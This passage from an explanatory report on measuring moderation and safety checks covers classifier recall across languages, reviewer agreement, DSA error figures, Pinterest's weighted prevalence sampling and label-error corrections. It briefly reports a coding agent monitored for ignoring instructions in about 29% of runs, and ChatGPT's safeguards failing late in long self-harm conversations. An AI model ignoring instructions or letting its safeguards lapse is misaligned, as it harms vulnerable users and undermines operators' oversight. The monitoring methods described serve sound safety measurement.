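| Gambling harm | 85.6% | 0% | 100% (20.0%) | 100% (56.6%) | 100% (73.4%) |

The apparent 100% in the last three rows comes from fewer than 120 harmless cases per category, too few to rule out a false positive rate of 3.2%. But the harmless cases were deliberately difficult, so ordinary traffic would probably produce fewer false flags. Results might be closer to these on a platform where most messages are about money or dating.

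The audit also covered Ukrainian and several mixed forms, including Surzhyk, a blend of Ukrainian and Russian.

| Language group | Cases | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,410 | 88.6% | 1.3% |
| Ukrainian, original | 337 | 92.6% | 4.3% |
| Ukrainian, translated from English | 238 | 94.1% | 0.8% |
| Surzhyk | 95 | 97.9% | 0% |
| Ukrainian–Russian switching | 84 | 95.2% | 0% |
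| Ukrainian–English switching | 85 | 100% | 2.3% |
| Ukrainian in Latin script | 83 | 97.6% | 0% |

The 4.3% false positive rate for original Ukrainian comes from seven messages, all of them minimal-edit contrasts. The service may classify such messages less accurately in Ukrainian, or some of the contrasts may have kept a trace of the harmful element, in which case they were mislabeled and the service was correct to flag them. Earlier in the study, a separate AI judge had rated 38 of the first 71 contrasts written by Google's Gemini as still harmful, and the author had them rewritten.

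Recall varied more by type of speaker than by language. The service flagged 95.1% of perpetrators' messages and 89.9% of victims' reports of ongoing harm, but only 63.6% of bystanders' reports. A platform that relies on bystanders could miss over a third of their reports, although the main runs didn't use the service's special settings for such reports. Recall also fell to 67.9% on cases written by a model that wrote nothing else in the test set. That figure covers only 28 harmful cases, but it suggests that the headline figure may overstate recall on messages from real people.

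The author ran the whole test three times on the same release. The decision changed at least once in 74 of the 2,332 cases (3.2%). Recall in a single English category varied by up to 3.4 percentage points between runs, so an operator that saw a three-point change after an update couldn't safely attribute it to the update. In a later run on a new release, overall recall rose from 90.5% to 94.3%. That run was meant to test an optional setting, but recall also rose on cases where the request was unchanged, so the author attributes the overall rise to the release.

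The study has two other limitations. A firm hired by the vendor paid for it, though the vendor had no editorial control, and only one person reviewed the labels.

### Flag rates on real posts

In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) built their benchmark, ModerationBench, from real posts on the social network Bluesky. It has four sets of 1,000 posts: random posts, posts that Bluesky's moderation had labelled, unlabelled posts that closely resemble the labelled ones, and posts from verified organisations. Two of the researchers independently judged every post against Bluesky's label definitions, and a third settled most of the disagreements.

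Humans flagged 2.4% of the random posts (one table in the paper gives 2.7%). The models' flag rates depended heavily on their instructions. Some runs gave the models Bluesky's full written policy. Others gave them short label definitions and examples of earlier decisions, either typical of each label ("prototypical") or as similar as possible to the post under review ("contextual").

| Model | Full written policy | Prototypical examples | Contextual examples |
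|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 6.7% | 23.1% | 49.2% |
| Qwen3.5 | about 3.4% | 21.8% | 33.2% |

Gemma 3 went from 28.1% with prototypical examples to 55.1% with contextual ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash stayed below 6% with every kind of example.

Contextual examples probably raise the rate of false flags because they place a harmless post among similar posts that Bluesky had labelled. A crude joke, for instance, appears with ten crude insults marked as "rude". Across ten models, false flags for rudeness rose from 523 with prototypical examples to 1,247 with contextual ones. With examples, the open models judged each post in three separate calls, for sexual, graphic and hostile content, and a flag from any call was enough to flag the post. Each harmless post therefore had three chances of a false flag, which may also explain why the rate was higher with examples than with written policy.

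Llama 4 flagged 49.2% of 1,000 random posts, or about 492. People found at most 27 harmful posts, so at least 465 of the flags were wrong. These wrong flags hit about 48% of all harmless posts and made up at least 94% of the flags.

### Three figures called "false positives"

A report could call either of those percentages "false positives", and could also use the term for the share of appeals that succeed. An example shows how far the three figures can differ. A hypothetical platform has a million messages, of which 10,000 are harmful. Its check flags 9,000 of the harmful messages and 9,900 of the harmless ones. One in ten of the wrongly flagged users appeals, compared with one in five of the rightly flagged users, who may feel they have nothing to lose. Reviewers decide every case correctly.

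| Figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmless messages flagged (false positive rate) | 9,900 / 990,000 | 1% |
| Share of flags that reviewers reject | 9,900 / 18,900 | 52% |
| Share of appeals upheld | 990 / 2,790 | 35% |

The false positive rate differs from the rejected share (1 minus precision) because of the base-rate effect. The appeal figure depends largely on who appeals. If half as many rightly flagged users appealed, the share of appeals upheld would rise from 35% to 52%, even though the check had not changed.

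ModerationBench's reviewers judged that 83.7% of the posts Bluesky had labelled were unsafe, so they rejected about 16% of the labels. The sample gave nine categories equal weight, so this isn't the rate for all of Bluesky's labels. The reviewers also saw each post without the surrounding conversation, so they may have rejected some labels that made sense in context.

Appeals can still give a lower bound on the number of wrongful removals, however unrepresentative the people who appeal are. In *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper by three Meta employees, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) treat each successful appeal as the platform's admission that a removal was wrong. In their example, a platform removes a million items and reverses 47,000 of those removals, or 4.7%. If it had promised an error rate of at most 3%, it has missed its target unless more than 36% of the reversals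 were themselves unjustified.

In the table's example, the 990 reversals show only that at least 5.2% of flags were wrong, when the true figure is 52%. A low number of reversals is therefore weak evidence of quality, and an operator can lower the number by refusing more appeals. The same applies to appeals against account bans at AI developers.

### What a review of flags can't show

None of the three figures includes the 1,000 harmful messages that the example platform's check missed. Reviewers don't see those messages if they are shown only flagged ones, and nobody appeals against a decision to leave a message alone.

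Reviewing only flagged posts can be misleading, as Bluesky's own moderation shows. On the random posts, it had a precision of 100% and a recall of 12%, which corresponds to about 3 of 24 harmful posts. A team that reviewed only the flags would have found no mistakes, even though about 21 harmful posts stayed unlabelled, and would have found the same if the system had caught all 24.

Majumdar and colleagues found the misses because they also reviewed unflagged posts. Of the 1,000 unlabelled posts that most resembled labelled ones, they judged 34.6% unsafe. Searching near known cases finds misses much faster than random sampling, but 34.6% isn't the platform's miss rate, because these posts were chosen for their resemblance to harmful ones. The random set allows a rough estimate of recall. Gemini 3.5 Flash found about 16 of the 24 harmful posts, and the 95% interval for its recall is 47% to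 82%.

User reports offer a partial substitute. If a platform correctly removes up to a million items and later confirms 140,000 reports of harmful items that it left up, its recall can't exceed 1,000,000 / 1,140,000, or about 88%. Agarwal and colleagues point out that this limit holds only if the million includes every harmful item of that kind that the platform removed, by whatever route. The true recall may be far lower, since many users never report the harmful items they see.

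### Reviewers who see the machine's score

Even the rejected share can be too low if reviewers defer to the system. A reviewer who sees a score of 0.97 has a reason to doubt their own reading of a borderline post, and under time pressure, confirming a flag is easier than justifying its rejection.

In a hypothetical set of 100 flags, 50 are wrong, and reviewers who don't see the scores reject all 50. If seeing the scores leads reviewers to confirm 15 of the wrong flags, they reject only 35 of the 100 flags, and precision appears to be 65% instead of its true value of 50%. An operator that trains its next classifier on these labels would also train it to repeat the old one's mistakes.

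Hiding the score from reviewers helps, but a reviewer whose queue contains only flagged items still knows that the system flagged every one. Operators can mix unflagged items into the queue, which also gives them some information about what the system missed. To measure how much the score influences reviewers, an operator could show it to a random half of them and compare how often the two halves reject flags.

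Reviewers can also repeat the machine's mistakes without seeing its score. Agarwal and colleagues note that reviewers usually share a rulebook, training and tools with the system they assess. If the system and its reviewers misread a rule in the same way, measured precision goes up and successful appeals go down. Both figures are then wrong for the same reason, yet they seem to confirm each other.

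### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

The usual test of reviewers is to give two of them the same items and count how often they agree. On ModerationBench's 1,000 random posts, the two annotators initially disagreed about 31, so their percentage agreement was 96.9%. Even agreement this high doesn't show that they judged the posts well, because two people who called every post safe without reading it would have agreed 100% of the time.

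Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

**κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The following table has the same 31 disagreements as the random posts, but the split between the cells is invented.

| | B: unsafe | B: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
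| A: unsafe | 11 | 16 | 27 |
| A: safe | 15 | 958 | 973 |
| Total | 26 | 974 | 1,000 |

Reviewer A calls 2.7% of posts unsafe and reviewer B calls 2.6%. If they chose at random at those rates, they would both say "unsafe" for 0.07% of posts and both say "safe" for 94.77%, so chance agreement is 94.84%. Kappa is therefore (0.969 − 0.9484) / (1 − 0.9484), or about 0.40. If half the posts in the sample were unsafe and the reviewers still had 31 disagreements, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa about 0.94.

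Kappa is low for the rare harm because nearly all the posts the reviewers agreed on were obviously safe. Of the 42 posts that at least one reviewer called unsafe, both called only 11 unsafe. An operator that relies on these labels to find rare harms should report that proportion alongside percentage agreement and kappa.

The sample's composition similarly affects published values. Majumdar and colleagues report a kappa of 0.813 for all 4,000 posts, about 30% of which were unsafe. Calculating kappa from their counts of disagreements gives almost exactly the same value, assuming that each annotator labeled about as many posts unsafe as the final labels did. The same calculation gives only about 0.3 to 0.4 for the random posts. In *SITO*, the AI judge agreed with the final labels on 96.7% of cases, slightly below the Bluesky annotators' agreement on random posts, but kappa was higher, at 0.935,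 because half the cases were harmful. The author had also revised the test set after seeing where the judge disagreed, which would tend to raise both figures.

Agreement was much lower on difficult cases. When two models gave a Bluesky post different labels, two of the researchers judged which label was better, and their agreement had a kappa of only 0.27. If an operator refers a disputed case to one person, a second person might well have decided it differently.

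### Clinicians' agreement at OpenAI

Reviewers with professional training also disagree. For OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 model responses in serious mental health situations. They agreed on whether a response was desirable in 71–77% of cases, which OpenAI calls "fair" reliability. The post doesn't include a kappa, but it would be between about 0.42 and 0.54 if half the responses were undesirable, and between about 0.09 and 0.28 if only a fifth were.

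These percentages put a rough limit on how far an operator can trust one clinician's label. Assume that every response has a correct label, and that each clinician is right with probability a, independently of the others. Two clinicians agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

**agreement = a² + (1 − a)²**

An agreement of 71% then implies that a is about 82%, and 77% implies about 87%. An automated check that was always right would appear wrong in 13–18% of cases if an operator compared it with one clinician. A majority vote of three clinicians would be right about 92–95% of the time. But if clinicians tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement overstates their accuracy, and extra votes help less.

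The conversations were deliberately challenging, so clinicians would probably agree more often on ordinary ones. Some of the disagreement may also reflect real differences in professional opinion, in which case no single label is correct. Operators should store each reviewer's judgement, not just the majority's. An operator that knows its reviewers' error rates can adjust a total for those errors, as Pinterest's samples will show, but it still can't tell from this which individual labels are wrong.

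### Error rates published under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. A standard template now includes accuracy (the share of all decisions that are correct), precision and recall. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the first figures reported in this format, from eight social media platforms for the second half of 2025.

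The three figures can be checked against each other. With accuracy A, precision p and recall r, wrong decisions are either missed violations or false flags. If all three figures come from the same items, the share of those items that break the rules must be

**θ = (1 − A) / [(1 − r) + r · (1/p − 1)]**

The last column of the table applies this formula to the reported figures.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations |
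|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube (user content) | 98.92% | 86.35% | 0.15% | 1% |
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | 2% or less |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
| YouTube (advertisements) | 97.70% | 96.27% | 99.96% | 59% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
| X | 98.84% | 99.80% | 98.65% | 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | over 100% |

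YouTube could have missed nearly every violation and still had an accuracy of almost 99% for user content, because about 99% of the items were harmless. A system that flagged nothing would have had the same accuracy.

The implied shares also suggest that the platforms measured recall on very different material. TikTok's figures fit a collection in which 96% of the items break the rules, which can't be a random sample of ordinary videos. It may consist mostly of items that TikTok's systems or users had already flagged, and recall on such a collection would leave out violations that nobody noticed. Snapchat's three figures can't all come from the same items, because together they imply more violations than items. The platform may have averaged results across countries or used different samples. The recall column therefore doesn't show that TikTok finds a larger share of its violations than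 Facebook does.

The law also requires a breakdown by official EU language, which would reveal the kind of gaps *SITO* looked for. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages. According to Trujillo and colleagues, X covered seven, while Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown.

Agarwal and colleagues cite the European Commission's count of about 165 million moderation decisions that users contested through platforms' internal complaint systems over two years. Platforms reversed about 30% of them. Independent dispute bodies outside the platforms overturned 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025, but from a much smaller and self-selected group of just over 1,800 disputes. Both percentages cover only contested decisions, so neither is the error rate for all moderation decisions.

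The DSA doesn't define how platforms should calculate accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a platform could define it as the share of decisions that no appeal has overturned. It could then improve its published accuracy by granting fewer appeals, without correcting any wrongful removals.

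## Estimating the true rate of violations from daily samples at Pinterest

Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, estimates daily what share of the content people viewed broke its rules. The system has run for more than a year, and Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*.

The rate of flagged content doesn't measure prevalence, the true rate of violations, because it also depends on the errors of the check. User reports are incomplete, partly because people who went looking for harmful content, such as a chatbot user who asks for weapon instructions and gets them, have little reason to report it. At Pinterest, prevalence correlates only weakly with the reports the company confirms.

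A probability sample avoids both problems. Every item has a known, nonzero chance of selection, whether or not a check flagged it or a user reported it. The operator can therefore estimate the violation rate across all traffic from a few thousand labels.

### From views of a post to model responses

Pinterest measures content that its users post, not the output of a model. Each post counts in proportion to its views:

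**θ = Σ(C·Y) / ΣC**

Here C is the number of views a post received that day, and Y is 1 if the post breaks the policy and 0 if it doesn't. A violating post with a million views counts as much as a million violating posts with one view each. Meta publishes a similar measure for Facebook and Instagram, and says it assumes that the impact of a violation is proportional to its views.

A chatbot's response usually has one reader. In that case, C is 1 for every response, and θ is the share of responses that are harmful. If responses differ in reach, an operator could instead use C to count, for example, the people who open a shared conversation or the actions an agent takes.

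The operator also has to decide whether blocked responses count. Meta counts only violations that people saw, so it excludes posts it removes before anyone views them. An AI operator that followed this rule would sample responses after its filters had acted. Sampling requests before the filters would instead measure how often people ask for harmful help. Meta's measure also leaves out private messages, whereas almost all chatbot traffic is private.

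*Wink* (2026) describes a similar measurement of model output. Its classifiers check 10% of a coding agent's daily traffic, about 8,000 runs, for misbehaviour such as ignoring instructions. In a random sample of 42,920 runs from five weeks, they found misbehaviour in about 29%. A plain random sample works well when the problem is this common. The 29% estimate is less certain than the sample size suggests, because the classifiers had to reach 80% precision, but the true rate also depends on their recall. If precision were 80% and recall 50%, the true rate would be about 46%.

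### Drawing and labelling the sample

Serious violations are much rarer, so a plain random sample wastes most of its labels. At a prevalence of 0.1%, 10,000 labels would find about ten violations. Pinterest therefore gives posts a higher chance of selection if its existing safety models consider them risky. In production, each post's weight is

**w = C · (s + ε)**

where s is the risk score and ε is a small constant. The chance of selecting the post on any one draw, p, is its weight divided by the total weight of all posts. The constant keeps that chance above zero for posts with very low scores. A new post without a score gets a typical one, such as the day's median.

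Pinterest can draw the sample in a single pass through its logs. For each post with weight w, the system picks a random number U between 0 and 1 and computes −log(U)/w. It keeps the posts with the smallest results. Posts with larger weights tend to get smaller results, so they are more likely to stay in the sample.

A language model labels each sampled post using its images, its text and the written policy, and gives a short reason for each decision. The risk score plays no part in labelling. If it served as the label, measured prevalence would change whenever Pinterest updated its safety models, and any harm those models couldn't recognise would not be counted.

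Language models made daily measurement affordable. Dobi and colleagues report that labelling costs less than a tenth of what it did with human review. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) reports a cost of less than a thirtieth, but its baseline is a majority vote of three people.

Risky posts are overrepresented in the sample, so the raw share of violations is too high. The Hansen–Hurwitz ratio estimator corrects this by dividing each post's contribution by its chance of selection:

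**θ̂ = Σ(C·Y/p) / Σ(C/p)**

Both sums run over the sampled posts. If two posts have equal views, the one with half the chance of selection counts twice as much. Pinterest stores how each sampled post's views divide by country and by part of the app, so the same sample gives estimates for each. A chatbot operator could make similar estimates by language or model version. But a language with 1% of the traffic would get roughly 1% of the labels, and its interval would be about ten times as wide as the one for all traffic.

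### An example with a high-risk and a low-risk group

Suppose a chatbot gives a million responses in a day, and 1,000 of them are harmful. The operator uses a risk score to divide all the responses into a high-risk group and a low-risk group, and makes each high-risk response nine times as likely to be drawn as a low-risk one. With 20,000 draws, the expected results are as follows.

| | High-risk | Low-risk | Total |
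|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 100,000 | 900,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Harmful responses | 910 | 90 | 1,000 |
| Draws | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Harmful responses drawn | 91 | 1 | 92 |
| Weight of each draw (1/p) | 200,000 | 1,800,000 | |
| Weighted harmful responses | 18.2 million | 1.8 million | 20 million |
| Weighted responses | 2 billion | 18 billion | 20 billion |

In the raw sample, 0.46% of responses are harmful. The estimator gives 20 million / 20 billion, or 0.1%, which is the true prevalence.

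To find the confidence interval, the operator computes a residual for each draw, e = C·(Y − θ̂)/p. The standard error is then

**SE = √[Σe² / (m(m − 1))] / X̂**

where m is the number of draws and X̂ is the average of C/p. The 95% interval is θ̂ ± 1.96·SE, or 0.074% to 0.126% in the example. A plain random sample of the same size would contain about 20 harmful responses and give an interval of 0.056% to 0.144%. It would need about 58,000 labels to match the weighted sample.

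The one harmful response from the low-risk group contributes 9% of the estimate but almost half of the variance. By chance, the sample would contain no such response on about 37% of days. On those days the estimate would be 0.091%, and the interval would shrink from ±0.026 to ±0.019 percentage points even though the operator had learned less about low-risk traffic. Pinterest also calculates intervals by resampling the day's draws, and it flags days when a few heavily weighted violations dominate the estimate. Neither precaution helps when the sample contains no low-risk violations, and a new kind of harm that the risk score doesn't recognise would be in the low-risk group.

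### What the effective sample size measures

Pinterest's dashboards show an effective sample size next to each estimate, to indicate how much precision uneven weights may have cost:

**ESS = (Σa)² / Σa², where a = C/p**

If every draw has the same a, the effective sample size equals the number of draws. In the example, weighting narrowed the interval even though it reduced the effective sample size to about 12,200 out of 20,000. The effective sample size misses this improvement because the formula does not account for the extra harmful responses that the weighting found.

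For planning, Dobi and colleagues suggest approximating the half-width of the interval as 1.96·√(θ/ESS), where ESS is the effective sample size. In the example, this gives ±0.056 percentage points, more than twice the ±0.026 from the full formula. In their simulation, adding risk scores to the weights cut the effective sample size to 43% of the number of draws, yet the interval became about 46% narrower. The approximation would have predicted a wider one. An operator that used it to plan a sample would probably buy too many labels. Pinterest also monitors the number of violations in the sample.

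A low effective sample size is still a useful sign that the sampling relies too heavily on the scores. When Dobi and colleagues raised the risk scores to the fourth power, violations made up about 20% of the sample, but the effective sample size fell to about 1% of the draws. The interval was 2.9 times as wide as with unmodified scores.

Poor risk scores mostly make the estimate less precise. In another simulation, the researchers made the scores much worse at separating violations from other posts. The interval widened by 63%, but the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value. On real traffic, samples weighted by risk contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples weighted only by views.

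### Correcting for the labelling model's errors

The estimator corrects for uneven sampling but not for wrong labels. The identity for flag rates applies here too, with r and f now standing for the labelling model's recall and false positive rate. If prevalence is 0.1%, recall is 90% and the false positive rate is 0.1%, the measured rate is

**0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1% × 99.9% ≈ 0.19%**

The measured rate is almost twice the true one, and more than half of the apparent violations are false. For rare harms, missed violations distort the measured rate much less than false positives do. A recall of 90% can lower the measured rate by at most a tenth, whereas the relative effect of false positives grows without limit as prevalence falls. Pinterest therefore tunes its prompts to minimise false positives while keeping recall acceptable.

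The Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from the study of medical screening tests, solves the identity for the true prevalence:

**θ = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)**

In the example, (0.19% − 0.1%) / (0.9 − 0.001) gives 0.1%. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* points out that the correction fails if r equals f, because the labels then contain no information about prevalence. The correction also applies to AI models. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses it when one language model judges another's answers. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) estimates a model's failure rate from a small set of human labels and a much larger set of machine labels.

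The operator has to estimate r and f from a validation sample, and this adds uncertainty:

**Var(θ) ≈ [Var(measured rate) + θ²·Var(r) + (1 − θ)²·Var(f)] / (r − f)²**

When harm is rare, θ² is tiny, so uncertainty about recall hardly matters, but uncertainty about false positives counts almost in full. The next table applies the formula to the example with 20,000 draws. The last two rows use recall estimated from 200 harmful responses.

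| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.19% | 0.129% to 0.251% |
| Correction, error rates known exactly | 0.10% | 0.032% to 0.168% |
| Correction, f estimated from 20,000 harmless responses | 0.10% | 0.016% to 0.184% |
| Correction, f estimated from 5,000 harmless responses | 0.10% | −0.019% to 0.219% |

The uncorrected interval doesn't contain the true value, even though it is the narrowest. With only 5,000 harmless responses to estimate f, the operator can't rule out that there was no harm.

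False positives also cancel the benefit of the weighted sample. A false positive rate of 0.1% widens the interval from ±0.026 percentage points with perfect labels to ±0.061 before any correction, about the same as for a plain random sample of 20,000. The interval widens because the labelling model wrongly marks about ten low-risk responses as harmful, and each has nine times the weight of a high-risk response.

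The corrected estimate can be negative. If the operator overestimated f at 0.2%, the example would give a prevalence of about −0.01%. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) warn in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* that negative estimates are common, and that treating a test's error rates as certain misrepresents the uncertainty. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* reports that the usual interval based on a normal distribution also performs poorly. Resampling the validation data is a sensible alternative, and Dobi and colleagues allow for it.

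### Gold sets and changes in the labelling model

Pinterest checks its labelling models against gold sets, collections of posts that policy experts have labelled. It launches a new prevalence metric only if the model's results are close enough to a majority vote of three human reviewers. After launch, people also review a random part of each day's sample.

A gold set can show which of two models is better, but its error rates don't belong in the Rogan–Gladen correction. Tian and colleagues describe a gold set for adult content that has similar numbers of violating and harmless posts and deliberately emphasizes difficult cases. On this set, the false positive rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash was up to 57 percentage points higher than that of a single non-expert reviewer. If the model had that false positive rate on ordinary posts, it would label more than half of the platform as adult content. For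 the correction, Pinterest instead estimates error rates from posts drawn with the same known probabilities as the main sample, and weights them in the same way.

A change in the labelling model can look like a change in the content. For one policy, Dobi and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro had a recall 4 points above a single human reviewer's, while Claude Opus 4.6 was 14 points below. If the reviewer's recall were 85%, Claude would find about a fifth fewer violations than Gemini. Pinterest therefore pins the version of its labelling model where the provider allows it, and stores the versions of the model, prompt and policy with every run.

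Tian and colleagues add two recurring tests. One reruns the same model and prompt on an unchanged gold set, so a different result points to a technical fault or to randomness in the model. The other uses the newest gold-set posts to check whether the model handles new kinds of content. When a policy changes, experts relabel the gold set under the new rules to see which labels change. This comparison doesn't show how much prevalence would change, because the gold set deliberately contains a higher share of rare and difficult cases than ordinary traffic. Pinterest also relabels earlier samples periodically to keep the series comparable over time.

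In normal operation, Pinterest publishes the uncorrected rate on its internal dashboards. This is reasonable for following trends, because a constant f adds nearly the same amount every day and mostly cancels out in comparisons between days, but the level is still wrong. As a rule of thumb, Pinterest applies the correction once f reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. At a true prevalence of 0.1% and a recall of 90%, f would have to stay below 0.01% for the correction to be unnecessary. To establish this with 95% confidence, people would need to review about 30,000 harmless posts without finding any false positives.

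### Detecting a rise and checking it

The minimum detectable change is the smallest real change that a comparison would detect with a given probability, here 80%, while allowing a 5% chance of a false alarm. Pinterest compares the averages of two seven-day periods. If h is the half-width of the daily interval, then

**minimum detectable change ≈ 0.76 · h / θ**

as a share of the usual rate. Dobi and colleagues give typical values for three policies.

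| Policy | Labels per day | Minimum detectable change |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50,000 | 6.0% |
| B | 100,000 | 6.5% |
| C | 10,000 | 5.0% |

Policy C needs the fewest labels, presumably because its violations are more common or its risk scores are better. The 6% change is relative, such as a rise from 0.100% to 0.106%. A plain random sample would have to contain about 620 violations each day to reach this precision.

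The measurement in the chatbot example is far less sensitive. With perfect labels, the minimum detectable change is about 20%. With the labelling errors above, true prevalence would have to rise by about half, from 0.10% to 0.15%, for the change to be detectable, because false positives add noise and make up much of the measured rate.

The formula also assumes that errors on different days are unrelated. If the errors on every pair of days in a week had a correlation of 0.2, the minimum detectable change would be about 48% larger. Pinterest treats the formula as a best case and compares its result with past variation.

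An alarm notifies the responsible employee when a weekly change exceeds the minimum detectable change. If this threshold is 6%, the alarm will miss a true rise of exactly 6% about half the time, because random error will put the measured rise below the threshold. The true rise would have to be about 7.8% for the alarm to go off 80% of the time.

When an alarm goes off, Pinterest checks whether the rise is real. It runs the labelling model again on the same posts, and experts examine the apparent violations that most influence the estimate. If the labelling model caused the rise, Pinterest re-estimates the model's error rates and corrects the estimates for the affected days. The false positives that experts find are usually borderline posts, not plainly innocent ones, so even a false rise may reflect a worse experience for users.

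This procedure is better at detecting a false rise than a false fall. Experts who review apparent violations won't find the ones that the labelling model missed, so a drop in its recall could hide a real increase in harm. Rerunning the model won't reveal a mistake that it makes consistently. If an operator examined only rises, its corrections would push the published series downwards over time. The operator should apply the same checks to falls of the same size, and include posts that the model labelled harmless in the review.

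Labelling more samples doesn't always reduce daily variation in the estimates. In many policy areas, Dobi and colleagues attribute this variation less to sampling error than to inconsistent labelling and changes in the mix of topics.

### What Pinterest withholds

Pinterest doesn't publish absolute prevalence for its sensitive policies, nor the error rates of its labelling models for each policy. It gives only relative figures, such as differences from a human reviewer. Outsiders can check the mathematics on the simulated data. But they can't compare f with the measured rate, so they can't tell how much of any published trend might come from false positives.

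*Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) gives absolute rates for two unnamed categories, about 3.6% and 1.3% of views in one experiment. The categories may not be violations, since the paper's examples of categories are recipes, gardening and AI-generated content. Xu and colleagues treat the language model's labels as correct, so their intervals don't account for labelling error.

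### Other ways to save labels

Xu and colleagues reuse Pinterest's daily labels to compare versions of the product in about 100 experiments a day. They divide posts into bands by risk score and use the daily sample to estimate the share of views in each band that belong to a category. To evaluate a new version, they count its views in each band, which requires no new labels. In about 300 checks, the method's 95% interval contained the estimate from direct labelling 92% of the time.

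The method assumes that a score means the same thing in every version. In a test of this assumption with two filters that removed high-scoring posts, direct labelling showed reductions of 19% and 24% in the two categories, while the reused labels showed 27% and 36%. Sampling error could explain each gap, but the reused labels showed the larger reduction both times. A filter can also change what the remaining scores mean, because the posts that replace the removed ones may be riskier than their scores suggest. An AI operator using this method to measure the effect of a new safeguard should therefore label some fresh responses from each version.

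*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) reduces the number of labels by changing how items are sampled. The method divides traffic into groups called strata and gives each a share of the labels equal to its share of traffic. Within each stratum, items with higher risk scores are more likely to be sampled. Fixing the number of labels per stratum removes one source of random variation.

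The largest of the six datasets is private and has an error rate of 0.44%. With 500 labels, the method, which combines strata with weighting by score, was as precise as a plain random sample of about 3,200. With the same number of labels, weighting alone matched a random sample of about 2,100, and strata alone matched one of about 1,300. With 2,500 labels, weighting alone did slightly better than the combination, and it did clearly better in one test on handwritten digits. The combination helps when error rates differ enough between strata to outweigh the precision lost by tying each stratum's number of labels to its size.

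If the chatbot operator used its two risk groups as strata, the high-risk group would get only 2,000 of the 20,000 labels, and the operator would lose the benefit of concentrating on risky responses. Strata based on language or model version would suit this method better. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro also assume that every label is correct, so their savings don't account for the false positives that dominate Pinterest's error analysis.

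In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (October 2026), Choi, Kuai and colleagues tested whether using a machine judge reduces the number of human labels needed for a given precision. An operator can have people check a random sample of answers directly, or have them check just enough answers to estimate the judge's error rates and then correct the judge's results. The researchers compared the two methods using eight models that judged one another's answers to multiple-choice questions.

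Using a judge saved human labels in only 6 of 56 pairings on a text benchmark, and in none on a benchmark with images. In the best case, checking answers directly took 1.45 times as many human labels as using a judge. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5, it was right 84% of the time, but learning its error rates took four times as many human labels as checking GPT-5.5's answers directly. Most of GPT-5.5's answers were correct, so a judge could score well by accepting nearly everything. More machine judgements don't remove the need for these human labels, because they don't reduce the uncertainty about the judge's error rates.

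For direct checking, the researchers grouped answers by the model's stated confidence and sampled each group in proportion to its size. With 200 labels, the typical error in GPT-5.5's estimated accuracy was 2.46 percentage points, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample. Giving every group the same number of labels raised the error to 4.56 points. The method only needs stated confidence to separate answers that are more likely to be right from those that are less likely, even though stated confidence was often far from the actual chance of being right.

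These comparisons assume that human labels are correct and the judge's error rates are stable. They also favour the judge, because they leave out the work of finding enough correct and incorrect answers to calibrate it.

The same formula applies to rare harms. For the labelling model in the chatbot example, with a false positive rate of 0.1%, the ratio is about 0.8, so direct human review would need fewer labels. With a false positive rate of 0.01%, the ratio rises to about 7.6, so direct review would need more. Human reviewers would also need a very low false positive rate for direct review to work at this prevalence. This comparison is for a single estimate. Pinterest measures prevalence every day, so it can spread the work of learning its labelling model's error rates over many days, as long as those rates don't change.

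## Rising risk within a session in ChatGPT's conversations about self-harm

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 26, 2025) admitted that ChatGPT's safeguards can sometimes be "less reliable in long interactions". ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but break OpenAI's rules many messages later. OpenAI explained that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. That month, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged part in his death. OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied responsibility, according to PolitiFact's *Chatbots’ ‘friend’-like qualities draw scrutiny*.

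A check that judges one exchange at a time can catch an answer that plainly breaks the rules, even late in a conversation. It is more likely to miss danger that appears only when several messages are read together. For example, a request for help finding a new home for a dog is ordinary on its own, but it may be a warning sign if the user wrote twenty messages earlier that they wanted to die.

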